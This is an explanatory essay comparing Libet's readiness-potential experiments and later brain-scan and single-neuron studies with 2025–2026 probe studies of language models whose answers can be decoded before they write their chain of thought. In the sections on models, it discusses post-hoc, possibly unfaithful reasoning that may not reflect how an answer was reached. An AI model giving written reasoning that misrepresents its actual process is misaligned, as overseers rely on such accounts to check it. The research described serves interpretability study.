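# Decisions that appear to precede deliberation: Libet-style findings in brains and language models

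## The two kinds of finding and the argument built on them

A Libet-style finding is a measurement in which some sign of what a person will do appears before the person reports having decided to do it. The name comes from the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who compared when brain activity began before a hand movement with when people said they first wanted to move. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported something similar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of these programs write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers can often predict the answer from the program's internal numbers before it has written any reasoning. In both fields, some people have concluded that deliberation comes too late to make the choice.

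### One brain trial and one model run

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) placed electrodes on students' scalps and over the muscles of the right forearm. In each trial, a student looked at the centre of a small round screen while a spot of light circled its edge like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After the first circuit, the student flicked the wrist or fingers whenever the urge arose, without planning when. Within a few seconds, the student told the experimenter where the spot had been at the first awareness of wanting to move. This gave the W time, the reported moment of the urge or intention, while the forearm electrodes gave the moment of the movement itself. The researchers averaged the scalp recordings over 40 such trials, and the averaged voltage began to drift a few hundred milliseconds before the average W time.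 Here, "the decision came first" means only that this averaged voltage changed before the average reported time.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small language models yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. (It is, because Mbappé is a footballer and football boots have studs.) They gave the model the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes", told it to reason in writing before answering, and ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step:". They saved the numbers the model had computed at that final colon, before it had written a word. The model then wrote its reasoning and gave a letter. On most of their tasks, a simple classifier could predict the answer well from those numbers alone, which is what "the decision came first" means for a model.

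The same phrase describes two quite different findings. Libet's students made the same movement every time and decided only when to make it. The model decided which answer to give, and timing played no part. The brain result also applies to a batch of 40 trials, whereas the classifier scores each run individually.

### Scalp voltage, and averaging backward from a movement

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and a reference point elsewhere on the head. Libet and colleagues mostly used an electrode at the top of the head, with a reference behind the ears. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of a great many neurons, blurred by the skull, and most of that activity is unrelated to the movement being studied.

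Libet relied on the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in scalp voltage that appears before a self-initiated movement when many trials are averaged. Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in Freiburg in 1964. They had people bend a finger at irregular moments of their own choosing and found a drift that began about 1.5 seconds before the finger moved (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018, *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*). The drift is ten to a hundred times smaller than the brain's ordinary background rhythms, so it is hard to see on a single trial.

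Averaging makes it visible. The difficulty is that a self-initiated movement has no starting gun, so there is no external event by which to line the trials up. Kornhuber and Deecke lined them up by the movement and worked backward, at first by literally turning the tape over. This is time-locking. If $V_i$ is the voltage in trial $i$ and $T_i$ is the moment the muscle becomes active in that trial, the average at a time $\tau$ relative to movement is

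$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(T_i + \tau),$$

with $\tau$ negative before the movement. Activity that bears a steady relation to the movement survives the sum. Unrelated activity is as likely to push the voltage up as down at any given $\tau$, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which for 40 trials means to about a sixth of its size.

The method produces one averaged readiness potential per series of flicks, so Libet and colleagues could not say when the drift began on any one trial. They compared that average's onset with the mean W time for the series. The average also includes only stretches of recording that end in a movement. If the voltage drifted the same way at some other moment and the person sat still, there was no $T_i$, and the average excluded that stretch. In *What is the readiness potential?*, Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) build a rival account on this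 selection. In their account, the drift is what a fluctuating signal looks like when the analyst lines it up by the moments it crosses a threshold.

According to what Armstrong and colleagues call the classical interpretation, the drift is the brain preparing the particular movement that follows. According to newer proposals, the drift is a change in background activity that only alters the chance of a movement. The averaged curve alone doesn't show which is right.

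### How a language model gets from a question to an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, such as the colon at the end of "step by step:". For each token, each of the model's successive layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The last layer uses the activations at the most recent token to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to produce the next token. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes this way before its final answer.

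The activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the reasoning a model writes after the colon cannot affect the activations at the colon. Researchers can therefore run a finished text through the model again and read the activations at each point as they were when the model was writing.

Because each token is fed back into the model, every word of its reasoning is among its inputs by the time it produces "(B)", and can change the answer. A chain of thought is therefore both a possible cause of the answer and the only readable account the model gives of how it got there. In Libet's laboratory these were separate. The urge came before the flick and might have contributed to it, while the report about the spot came afterwards and could not have. Cox and colleagues also sampled tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and occasionally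 to a different answer.

### Probes, AUC and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the final answer, from activations. Cox and colleagues built theirs with little more than subtraction. For each task they ran 500 training questions, saved the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the colon, and sorted the runs by the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong. They took the mean activation of the "yes" runs, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}}$, and of the "no" runs, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$, and subtracted:

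$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

The result is a direction $\mathbf{w}$ in activation space that points from "no" to "yes". A new run's score is the cosine of the angle between its activations and $\mathbf{w}$, so a high score predicts "yes". They tested the probe on 500 further questions. They also shuffled which letter stood for which answer, so that a bias toward the letter B could not be mistaken for a bias toward "yes".

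Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different choice. Their models received a user's request together with a list of tools, meaning outside software functions such as one that sets the volume of a speaker, and either called a tool or did not. Their probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability,

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}}},$$

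and predicts a tool call when $\hat{y}$ is at least 0.5. They trained separate probes for the moment just before the reasoning and for a series of points within it.

Both groups grade their probes by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two runs ended in "yes" and had scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two ended in "no" and had scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The "yes" run scores higher in three of the four possible "yes"–"no" pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cutoff between "yes" and "no", so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean that nine predictions in ten are correct.

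A baseline of 0.5 is also not always the right comparison, because the wording of the question may reveal the answer. A classifier that uses only the text would then do well too. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose whether to intervene or hold back. A probe on one model's activations before its reasoning reached an AUC of 0.664, while a baseline built from the text alone reached 0.631, with overlapping margins of error. An answer should count as decodable only if the probe does better than a stated baseline of this kind.

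A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in producing the answer. Steering is the usual test for that. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how hard they push and its sign sets which way, and then count how often the answer changes. Any large enough push can derail a model, and a derailed model guessing between two options will change its answer about half the time. Cox and colleagues therefore compared their direction with random ones of the same length at right angles to it. If the probe's direction changes many more answers than the random ones do, it has some influence on the answer. That still leaves open whether the model's undisturbed runs depend on it, and at what point. EEG offers no equivalent test, because the electrodes only record.

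### The argument in four premises

In a later paper Haggard and Libet lay out the reasoning that made the brain experiment famous. If the conscious intention had come before the readiness potential, it could have started the brain's preparation, and conscious free will would be tenable. If it came after, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not the cause. Libet (1999) describes the view under threat as one on which conscious will appears at or before the start of the drift and commands the brain to act. In a form that covers models too, the argument has four premises:

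1. An early signal precedes conscious or written deliberation.
2. That signal is the decision.
3. So the deliberation does not produce the choice.
4. A free choice requires that the deliberation produce it.

If all four hold, the choice is not free.

The third premise is an intermediate conclusion that follows easily from the first two. A decision settles what to do or answer, unlike an urge or a leaning, which can still reverse. If the matter was settled before deliberation began, deliberation cannot have settled it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, about which Libet and colleagues were more careful than many of their readers. They wrote that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act" before awareness. A person can prepare to do something and then not do it, so if the early signal is only preparation, the third premise no longer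 follows.

Even the first premise fits the brain experiment only loosely. Libet's students did not deliberate. They had no reason to flick at one moment rather than another, so their choice of moment was arbitrary, and the W time marks an urge. Libet and colleagues themselves said that their evidence does not exclude conscious control of acts that follow conscious deliberation. *The performance of mind* also points out that the students had already consciously decided to move at some point, and only their awareness of the exact timing came late.

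The first premise fits language models better than brains, because models write out a deliberation that the answer can precede. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) takes earlier probe studies to have established that models encode answers before the reasoning text. Researchers often move from there to the second premise without argument. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that they commonly treat a successful answer probe as evidence of a decision, and disputes the practice. The fourth premise rarely comes up in this work. Cox and colleagues want to know whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer, and the third premise is already enough to raise that concern.

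Different findings bear on different premises. Libet's clock experiment is the original evidence for the first premise, that there is an early signal, and his proposal that people can veto an urge bears on whether deliberation can still change what they do. Brain scans and recordings from single neurons extend the first premise to longer delays and to choices between options. An experiment on charity donations tests whether the early signal appears when the choice matters to the chooser. Probe studies of answers and tool calls provide the evidence for the first premise in language models.

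The accumulator model, the rival account of the readiness potential, challenges the second premise and the idea that the drift has an onset worth timing. Work on whether a readable answer amounts to a decision, including evidence from steering, challenges the second premise for language models. The psychologist Daniel Wegner separately supported the third premise by arguing that the feeling of willing an act is an inference, not a direct perception of causing it. Studies that follow a model's answer through its reasoning test that premise more directly, because they can find the point at which the answer stops changing. Comparing brains with models matters for the first three premises because evidence from one may count for little in the other. The fourth premise is a claim about what freedom is, which philosophers dispute and no recording or probe can test.

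## Libet's clock experiment and the veto

Libet and colleagues based their conclusion on five people. They had recruited six right-handed college students, but one had such a faint readiness potential that they could use little of her data. The others each attended six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart, after at least one training session. Although the sample was small, the main comparison covers 37 series of about 40 flicks each, or roughly 1,500 movements.

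### A session with the clock

Each trial began with a tone. The student then had one to three seconds to relax and blink before the spot started moving from twelve o'clock. Numbers around the edge divided the circle into 60 "seconds", each lasting about 43 milliseconds (ms) of real time. A student who blinked after the spot started moving had to wait for another full turn before flicking, because Libet and colleagues did not want the need to blink to determine when the student flicked.

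Libet and his colleagues also wanted the flicks to be spontaneous. They told one group of three students from the start, and the other group in later sessions, to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time". After each series they asked whether any flicks had come as a surprise, with no urge beforehand. Three of the five students reported some, usually only a few. This is some evidence that the students were not inventing an urge for every flick just because the instructions mentioned one.

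The students reported the urge in one of two ways. In some sessions they read off the spot's position as a number. In others, the computer moved the spot after the flick to one of 40 stopping places, 15 ms apart, and the student said whether the urge had come before the spot's time at that place, after it, or at the same moment. Each "urge first" answer then moves the estimated W time one 15-ms step earlier, counting back from the latest stopping place. In one series the stopping places ran from 400 ms before the movement to 200 ms after it. The student put the urge first 19 times and called it a tie 8 times, and a tie counts as half:

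$$W = 200 - 15 \times \left(19 + \tfrac{8}{2}\right) = -145 \text{ ms}.$$

The minus sign marks times before the movement. The two methods gave similar W times, so the result does not depend on reading numbers off a dial.

The result could still depend on how well people judge where a moving spot was when something happened. To check this, Libet and colleagues ran two other kinds of series. In one, the students reported when they felt they had actually moved. In the other, they stayed still and reported when they felt a faint pulse, which the experimenter delivered to the back of the right hand at random moments. The computer recorded the true time of each pulse, so the difference between the true and reported times measured the student's error.

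### The 343 milliseconds

On average, the students placed the urge 204 ms before the muscle became active, and they placed the pulse 47 ms before it happened. Nobody can feel a pulse before it arrives, so Libet and colleagues treated the 47 ms as a bias in reporting and subtracted it from the W time:

$$-204 - (-47) = -157 \text{ ms},$$

which they rounded to 150 ms before the movement.

The students also placed the movement 86 ms before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students had noticed something tied to the brain's outgoing command rather than a sensation from the arm. That may be right, but two of the three kinds of report were still too early to take at face value, and nobody could check the third, the report of the urge.

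They then sorted the 37 series by the shape and timing of the readiness potential, which also matched what the students said about planning. The times below are averages, in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

| Kind of series | Number of series | Drift began | Reported urge (W) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: the student planned some flicks ahead | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
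| Type II: every flick felt spontaneous | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
| Type III: every flick felt spontaneous, and the drift began late | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

The well-known gap of about a third of a second comes from the type II series, in which the readiness potential began on average 535 ms before movement and the reported urge to move (W) came 192 ms before it, a difference of 343 ms. Correcting each W time for the error in reporting the time of a skin pulse in the same session increased the gap slightly, to 366 ms across the 14 series with the necessary data.

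The onset of the drift is less certain than these figures suggest. One investigator judged it by eye and a second checked it. Libet and colleagues also calculated the onset more mechanically, as the point after which 90% of the area under the curve fell. The two methods agree closely for the type II series, at 535 and 527 ms. For the five type III series, the calculation moves the onset from 270 to 517 ms and widens the gap from 87 to 334 ms. The drift comes first with either method, but the size of its lead in the type III series depends largely on how onset is defined.

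An average can also mislead if a few trials with very early drifts drag its onset forward. Libet and colleagues answered that the averaged drift began before the mean W time in all 37 series, which a few freak trials could hardly produce every time. They also compared individual W times with the averaged onset, and in 26 of the 36 series they could check, not a single W time came before it. This is a good answer to the worry about freak trials. It does not help against a bias that affects every series alike, such as the one that the accumulator model finds in averaging backward from movements. (They did consider a version in which fluctuating activity has to reach a threshold, and replied that something must still start the rise toward it.)

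### Libet's conclusion

Libet and colleagues concluded that a spontaneous act such as flicking the wrist "can and usually does begin unconsciously". They considered the triviality of the movement an advantage. Because the flick meant nothing and could come at any moment, they reasoned, no outside influence or motive controlled it, which made it an ideal example of a free act. They expected the result to extend to other spontaneous acts that people perform without deliberating.

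Libet and his colleagues thought conscious control was still possible. The urge became conscious 150 to 200 ms before the muscle moved, which they thought left time to call the movement off. The students had described doing this, sometimes holding back an urge and waiting for another one. In 1985 Libet again argued that spontaneous acts begin unconsciously but that consciousness can still veto them.

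The veto is hard to reconcile with the argument that people later built on Libet's experiment. If a person can still cancel a movement at the W time, the movement was not yet settled when the drift began, so the early signal was not a decision in the sense the argument requires.

The evidence for the veto was weak in 1983. Libet and colleagues detected readiness potentials by averaging EEG recordings backward from the moment of movement. Abandoned urges produced no movement, so the researchers could not tell whether a readiness potential had come before them. Their only evidence that the urges had occurred was the students' own reports.

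### How far to trust the clock

Later researchers have mostly found the same order of events, but with different W times. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews these studies. W averaged 355 ms before the movement in Haggard and Eimer's experiment, 228 ms in Lau and colleagues', 150 ms in Schurger and colleagues', and 74 ms in Rigoni and colleagues'. Part of the spread comes from how movement is defined, since a button goes down some time after the muscle becomes active. Even the earliest of these averages falls after Libet's 535-ms onset, so the order looks fairly reliable, but the size of the gap does not. Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the W time is inaccurate and may mislead.

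The most complete replication, by Dominik and colleagues in 2018, shows how unreliable the correction for bias is. According to Triggiani and colleagues, its average W time was 105 ms later than Libet's, or roughly 100 ms before the movement. Its participants reported the skin pulse about 146 ms after it occurred, whereas Libet's students had reported it 47 ms before, a difference of 193 ms. Libet's correction would therefore move W in the replication from about 100 to about 245 ms before the movement. In Libet's own data, the correction moved W closer to the movement, and by only a third as much. Dominik and colleagues attribute the differences to training, because Libet's students had practised on skin pulses and learned the true times afterwards, while their own participants had not. If so, the 47 ms bias partly reflects how Libet's laboratory taught people to use the clock.

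Wording also affects the reported times, though less. A 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues, summarised by Triggiani and colleagues, pooled almost 40 Libet-style studies. When the instructions used "urge" instead of "intention", the interval between the reported urge and the reported movement was 28 ms longer. Asking participants when their finger moved, instead of when they pressed the button, lengthened the interval between intention and movement by 14 ms. Both effects are much smaller than a gap of 343 ms. But people may be reporting different things when asked about an "urge" and an "intention", since the times they give differ.

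Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, introduced the clock long before Libet to study how people misjudge the timing of what they see and hear. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) traces its history and lists the known distortions. People remember a moving pointer as further along than it was. They report events later when the pointer moves fast and earlier when it moves slowly. They also place loud sounds earlier than soft ones. That last result matters most for Libet's correction, because it shows that the error depends on the event. The error for a faint pulse on the hand may differ from the error for an urge, which can't be measured because an urge leaves no independent record of its timing. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check the W time objectively. They relied on its consistency, but reports with a steady bias would be just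 as consistent.

Researchers still use much the same task, with more safeguards. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, tested 78 people and excluded anyone who said they often planned the keypress ahead. Any clock report is ambiguous, however. If someone presses the key at one o'clock and places the intention at three o'clock, the intention could have come 427 ms after the press or 2,133 ms before it. Shum and colleagues calculate W using the shorter interval, so they would wrongly place an intention that really came 2,133 ms before the press after it.

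### Interrupting people before they move

One alternative to Libet's clock is to probe people's intentions before they act. Matsuhashi and Hallett introduced this method in 2008, and *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) describes and tests it. Participants move whenever they like while a beep sounds at a random moment. If they are intending to move when they hear it, they must hold back; otherwise, they ignore it.

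The researchers then look at when the ignored beeps occurred relative to each movement. Ignored beeps are common long before the movement, because the participant has no intention yet. They become rare closer to the movement, because the participant now notices an intention when a beep sounds and holds back. They reappear just before the movement, because it is too late to stop. The start of this gap marks the beginning of awareness, and its end marks the point of no return.

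By this method, people become aware of an intention about 1.5 seconds before moving, compared with about 0.15 seconds by the clock. That is well before Libet's type II drift began. Awareness may still follow the start of the readiness potential, which Verbaarschot and colleagues put at up to 2 seconds before movement. But a tenfold difference between two methods of timing an intention is unlikely to be noise. Verbaarschot and colleagues suggest that an intention develops over time and that the clock method makes people report it as an instant. If so, the two methods detect different stages of one process.

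A beep might prompt the intention it is meant to detect, or push someone into moving. When Verbaarschot and colleagues compared trials with and without beeps in 16 people, participants moved about 300 ms earlier with beeps, but the brain's preparation did not change. Asking people to report on their intentions did reduce the size of the readiness potential, whereas Libet and colleagues had detected no such effect. If the newer result holds, the reporting required in the clock experiment changes the signal being timed.

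### Mele's distinction between an urge and a decision

Even if both times were exact, it would still be unclear what began 535 ms before the movement. The philosopher Alfred Mele, who co-wrote the review by Triggiani and colleagues, objects that Libet conflated wanting to do something, which inclines a person toward it, with intending to do it, which settles the matter, at least for now. In the review's example, a man wants to attend two parties that take place at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. His wants leave open where he will go. When he decides on San Diego, he forms an intention and starts making travel plans.

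An urge is a kind of wanting, and people often have urges that they do not act on and may firmly intend not to act on. So the early drift might reflect a growing urge, or the brain getting ready in case the person moves, while the decision comes later, perhaps around the W time or after it. This reading fits Libet's procedure. His instructions described the experience as "wanting", an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", and the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge". They also distinguished the urges they acted on from those they let pass. If an urge can pass without a movement, the W time is when people noticed an urge, and the experiment did not time a decision.

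Mele also distinguishes proximal intentions, which are to act now, from distal intentions, which are to act later. When Libet's students agreed to take part, they formed a distal intention to flick their wrist once per trial, when an urge came. They then only had to decide, on each trial, which urge to act on.

A defender of Libet could reply that Mele's distinction makes no practical difference here. When nothing is at stake, a person who feels the urge will usually go along with it, so whatever produces the urge effectively produces the movement. That seems right for most of the flicks, but only because the task leaves participants almost nothing to decide, which limits what the experiment can show.

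A 1990 experiment by Keller and Heckhausen, which Triggiani and colleagues describe, suggests that the readiness potential does not mark a decision to move. Keller and Heckhausen had people count down from 3,521 in threes and watched for small movements of the wrist or fingers. Movements that the participants made without noticing also followed a readiness potential, though a smaller one, so the potential can occur without a conscious decision.

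Haggard and Eimer compared trials on which participants reported early awareness with those on which they reported late awareness. If the readiness potential caused the awareness, it should have begun earlier on trials with early awareness, but it tended to begin later. The lateralised readiness potential, which compares the two sides of the brain and shows preparation to move one particular hand, did begin earlier on those trials. This is consistent with the readiness potential being background activity loosely related to movement, and with awareness accompanying the more specific preparation that follows. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and relied on the same doubtful clock.

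### A duel with a red light

If the drift is only an urge or preparation, people should be able to stop after it has begun. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this without relying on participants' memory of a clock. They built a computer system that detects the readiness potential as it happens, and had participants compete against it. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the experiment, said in Electronic Design's *Berlin researchers develop test of free will* that he wanted to know whether everything after the early brain activity runs automatically or whether the person can still cancel the movement.

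The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the design. A green light came on, and after about two seconds participants could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed before the light turned red, which meant stop. In the first phase, the red light came on at random times, and the researchers used the EEG from that phase to train a classifier for each participant to predict when a press was coming. In the next phase, the classifier switched on the red light when it detected a readiness potential in the EEG.

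Participants could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light appeared more than about 200 ms before the movement would have started. If it appeared later, they started to move anyway. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues call this limit the point of no return. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) discusses the practical implications for systems that would brake a car as soon as they detect the driver's intention. Such a system could brake too soon, because the signals it detects do not necessarily reflect a final decision.

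This is much better evidence than the students' abandoned urges, and it counts against treating the start of the drift as the decision. However, the classifier was imperfect. When the red light came on and no press followed, there was no movement to confirm that the person had been about to press, and on some trials they may not have been. The random red lights of the first phase provide a useful comparison, but they cannot be used to determine what would have happened on any single trial.

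The stop-signal experiment is weaker evidence for Libet's conscious veto. Participants stopped in response to a red light, as they had agreed to do beforehand, whereas Libet had in mind a person who notices an urge and, unprompted, decides against it. Responding quickly to a stop signal may not require such reflection. The light also came on when the computer detected a brain signal, not when the participant reported an urge, so a participant may have stopped before being aware of any intention to stop.

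The timing is also a problem for Libet's veto. He placed it in the 150 to 200 ms between the conscious urge and the movement. If the point of no return falls 200 ms before the movement, the urge becomes conscious too late to be vetoed. A partial defence is that the 200 ms includes the time it takes to see a red light and react to it, which a veto from within would not need. Matsuhashi and Hallett's beeps gave a later point of no return, 130 ms before the movement. That would leave between 20 and 70 ms, which is very little time to notice an urge and reject it. If people are aware of their intention 1.5 seconds ahead, as the beeps suggest, they have more than a second. Whether there is time for a conscious veto therefore depends mostly on which measure of awareness is right.

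A movement may not have a single point of no return. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes a task in which people move on cue and must sometimes stop. Earlier studies had found that muscles could become more active even on trials where the person successfully stopped, so a movement can start in the muscle and still never appear. In this study, the movement went ahead only once the force on a sensor had dropped below a certain level. These findings suggest that commitment to a movement builds up in stages, and that people can halt some of the late stages.

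A veto might also begin unconsciously. Libet argued in 1999 that it need not, but Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, found evidence that it can. Their participants saw a cue that told them to press a key at once, told them to hold back briefly, or let them choose. On the free-choice trials, brain activity measured at the top of the head in the 150 ms before the cue predicted whether participants would press at once or hold back.

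If earlier brain activity has already settled whether a person will veto an action, the conscious veto does not give the person the control Libet hoped to restore. But briefly delaying a cued keypress is quite different from cancelling a spontaneous urge. Mele's objection about the readiness potential applies equally here, since activity that predicts holding back may be only a leaning toward it, which the person could still have overridden.

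## Predicting a choice from brain scans and single neurons

Libet's students always made the same movement, so the readiness potential could not show which of two actions a person would choose. It also preceded the reported urge by a short enough time for timing errors to matter. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to address both problems in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* by giving people two buttons and examining brain activity several seconds further back.

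### Left or right

Their participants lay in a scanner for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. fMRI locates activity much more precisely than EEG but is slow. The scanner took one image every two seconds, and the blood response lags neural activity by a few seconds.

A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second. When participants felt the urge, they chose the left or right button, pressed it immediately, and remembered which letter had been showing when they decided. They then picked that letter from the last three, or a hash sign if it had come earlier. On average they pressed 21.6 seconds into a trial, and in almost 90% of trials they reported deciding within the second before the press.

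Soon and colleagues tested 36 people, scanned 14 who had pressed the two buttons about equally often, and analysed 12. They did not ask people to balance their presses, because that would encourage planning. They searched each brain with a sphere three voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in radius. For every position of the sphere and every time point, they trained a classifier on nine five-minute runs and tested it on the tenth.

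Before the reported decision, activity in two regions predicted which button a participant would press. These were the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and a region stretching from the precuneus to the posterior cingulate cortex, further back near the midline. Frontopolar activity predicted the choice 7 seconds before the decision, or up to 10 seconds before it when corrected for the lag in the blood response. The prediction was about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier relied on the fine pattern of activity within the sphere. Neither region became more active overall before the decision.

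Activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps to plan movements, and the neighbouring pre-SMA was better for predicting when the press would come, from about 5 seconds ahead. Sakata, Itoh and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, also found that SMA activity rose several seconds before people moved a hand at a time they chose. So the brain activity that predicts *when* a person will act may be largely separate from the activity that predicts *what* they will do.

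No plausible error in reporting a letter could produce a lead of 7 seconds. Eight of the participants later repeated the task with a free choice of letters, which let them report decisions up to 10.5 seconds old. They still placed the choice of button an average of 962 ms before the press. It is harder to rule out that people had a button loosely in mind all along and called it a decision only when they pressed. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, consider this a very plausible strategy. Soon and colleagues reply that an early conscious choice would have shown up in the motor cortex, where they could decode nothing until around the time of the press. That seems a good reply if the early choice was firm, but a vague inclination might not reach the motor cortex. In a control experiment, Soon and colleagues told seven people when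 to choose a hand. The frontopolar cortex carried information about the choice while those people were consciously making it, so finding such information there does not show that a choice is unconscious.

### Adding or subtracting

Left and right presses use different fingers, so an early signal might reflect preparation to move a particular hand. Soon and three colleagues ruled this out in a follow-up published in 2013, which is reprinted in Soon (2017), *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*.

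Each second, the screen showed a letter, a single digit and four possible answers in the corners. When participants felt the urge to add or subtract, they noted the letter and then applied that operation to the digits on the next two screens. The screen after that showed the correct sum, the correct difference and two wrong numbers, in random corners, and participants pressed the button for the corner with their answer. They could not know which finger they would use until the answers appeared, and they could not pick the easier calculation because the digits came after the choice.

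In the 17 people whose data Soon analysed, brain activity up to 4 seconds before the reported decision predicted the operation with 59.5% accuracy in the middle of the frontopolar cortex and 59.0% in the precuneus and posterior cingulate. The regions and accuracies were much the same for the choice of button, so preparing to move a finger does not explain the result.

### Recordings from single neurons

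Each voxel in a brain scan combines the activity of a great many neurons. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, could record from individual neurons because surgeons had already placed electrodes deep in the brains of twelve patients with epilepsy to find where their seizures began. The patients performed Libet's clock task with a single key. The recordings covered 1,019 "units". About a third were single neurons, and the rest were small clusters of neurons that the electrodes could not separate.

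Of the 760 units in the medial frontal lobe, which includes the SMA, 128 fired faster or slower in the last 400 ms before the W time than in a baseline period 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before it. One neuron in the pre-SMA began to fire faster about 700 ms before W, going from 4 to 12 spikes per second. Moving all the W times by up to 200 ms made little difference to the number of units whose firing changed beforehand, so the result would hold even if the reported times were moderately wrong.

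A classifier using 256 units from the SMA could distinguish activity 700 ms before W from baseline activity on more than 80% of single trials. Fried and colleagues had combined these units from different patients as if they came from one brain. In a session where they recorded 37 units at once, the accuracy was 73% at 500 ms before W.

The 80% and the 60% in the scanning studies measure different things. The patients had only one key, so the classifier predicted that a decision to press was coming, not which action they would choose. It also worked only on recordings aligned to decisions that led to a movement, a restriction that matters for the accumulator model. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* makes the same distinction about Libet's experiment, in which activity might help cause a decision to occur without helping to select one option over another. Fried and colleagues did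 let three additional patients choose between hands and could predict the hand well above chance, but from only 83 units.

### What 60% accuracy means

Over a hundred presses, a 60% classifier would be right about 60 times, compared with 50 for a coin. Information theory puts the gain on a scale that runs from knowing nothing to knowing the answer. If a person presses both buttons equally often, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next press, the same as for a fair coin. Suppose a prediction is correct with probability $p$, whichever button it names. The uncertainty that remains is

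$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

and the prediction has removed $1 - H(p)$ bits. For 60% accuracy,

$$1 - H(0.6) = 1 - (0.442 + 0.529) \approx 0.03 \text{ bits},$$

and for 90% accuracy,

$$1 - H(0.9) = 1 - (0.137 + 0.332) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

The prediction from the scans therefore leaves 97% of the uncertainty in place. A 90% prediction would remove about eighteen times as much.

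The scans may provide even less than 0.03 bits of information about a single press. Soon and colleagues combined the around ten presses in each run into one "left" pattern and one "right" pattern for the classifier. Combining presses averages out some of the noise, so the accuracy for individual presses would probably be lower.

However, the calculation measures the information the researchers could extract, which may be much less than the brain contained. In the arithmetic study, the best accuracy after the decision was 64.2%, from a region involved in recalling arithmetic facts. In the button study, accuracy from the motor cortex reached only about 75%, or 0.19 bits, even after people had pressed the button and the choice was certainly settled. Low accuracy before a decision therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the choice was still open.

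### Predicting the next choice from the last one

A classifier with no brain data can predict choices as accurately as one that uses brain scans. Lages and Jaworska repeated the button task with 20 students outside a scanner and tried to predict each press from the one before. Their classifier was 61.6% accurate for the 12 students whose presses were balanced enough to meet the 2008 study's selection rule. For all the students they could analyse, it was 55.4% accurate, which was not reliably above chance. In a similar task with adding and subtracting, accuracy was 64.1%.

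The method works because people are poor at producing random sequences and tend to switch too often. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, give this example, where A is adding and S is subtracting:

S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

The sequence has five of each choice, but six of the nine steps from one choice to the next are switches. Someone who tossed a coin for the first choice and then always predicted a switch would average 6.5 correct predictions out of 10.

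If the scanner signal still contained a trace of the previous button press, a classifier could use it to predict the next press without detecting a new decision. Soon and colleagues had given several reasons to doubt this, including that accuracy rose with time since the previous trial. Lages and Jaworska accept that their behavioural results are not enough to dismiss the scanning results, but they point out that trials varied in length, so aligning them by the time of the decision could place leftover signal from short trials at the time of the apparent prediction.

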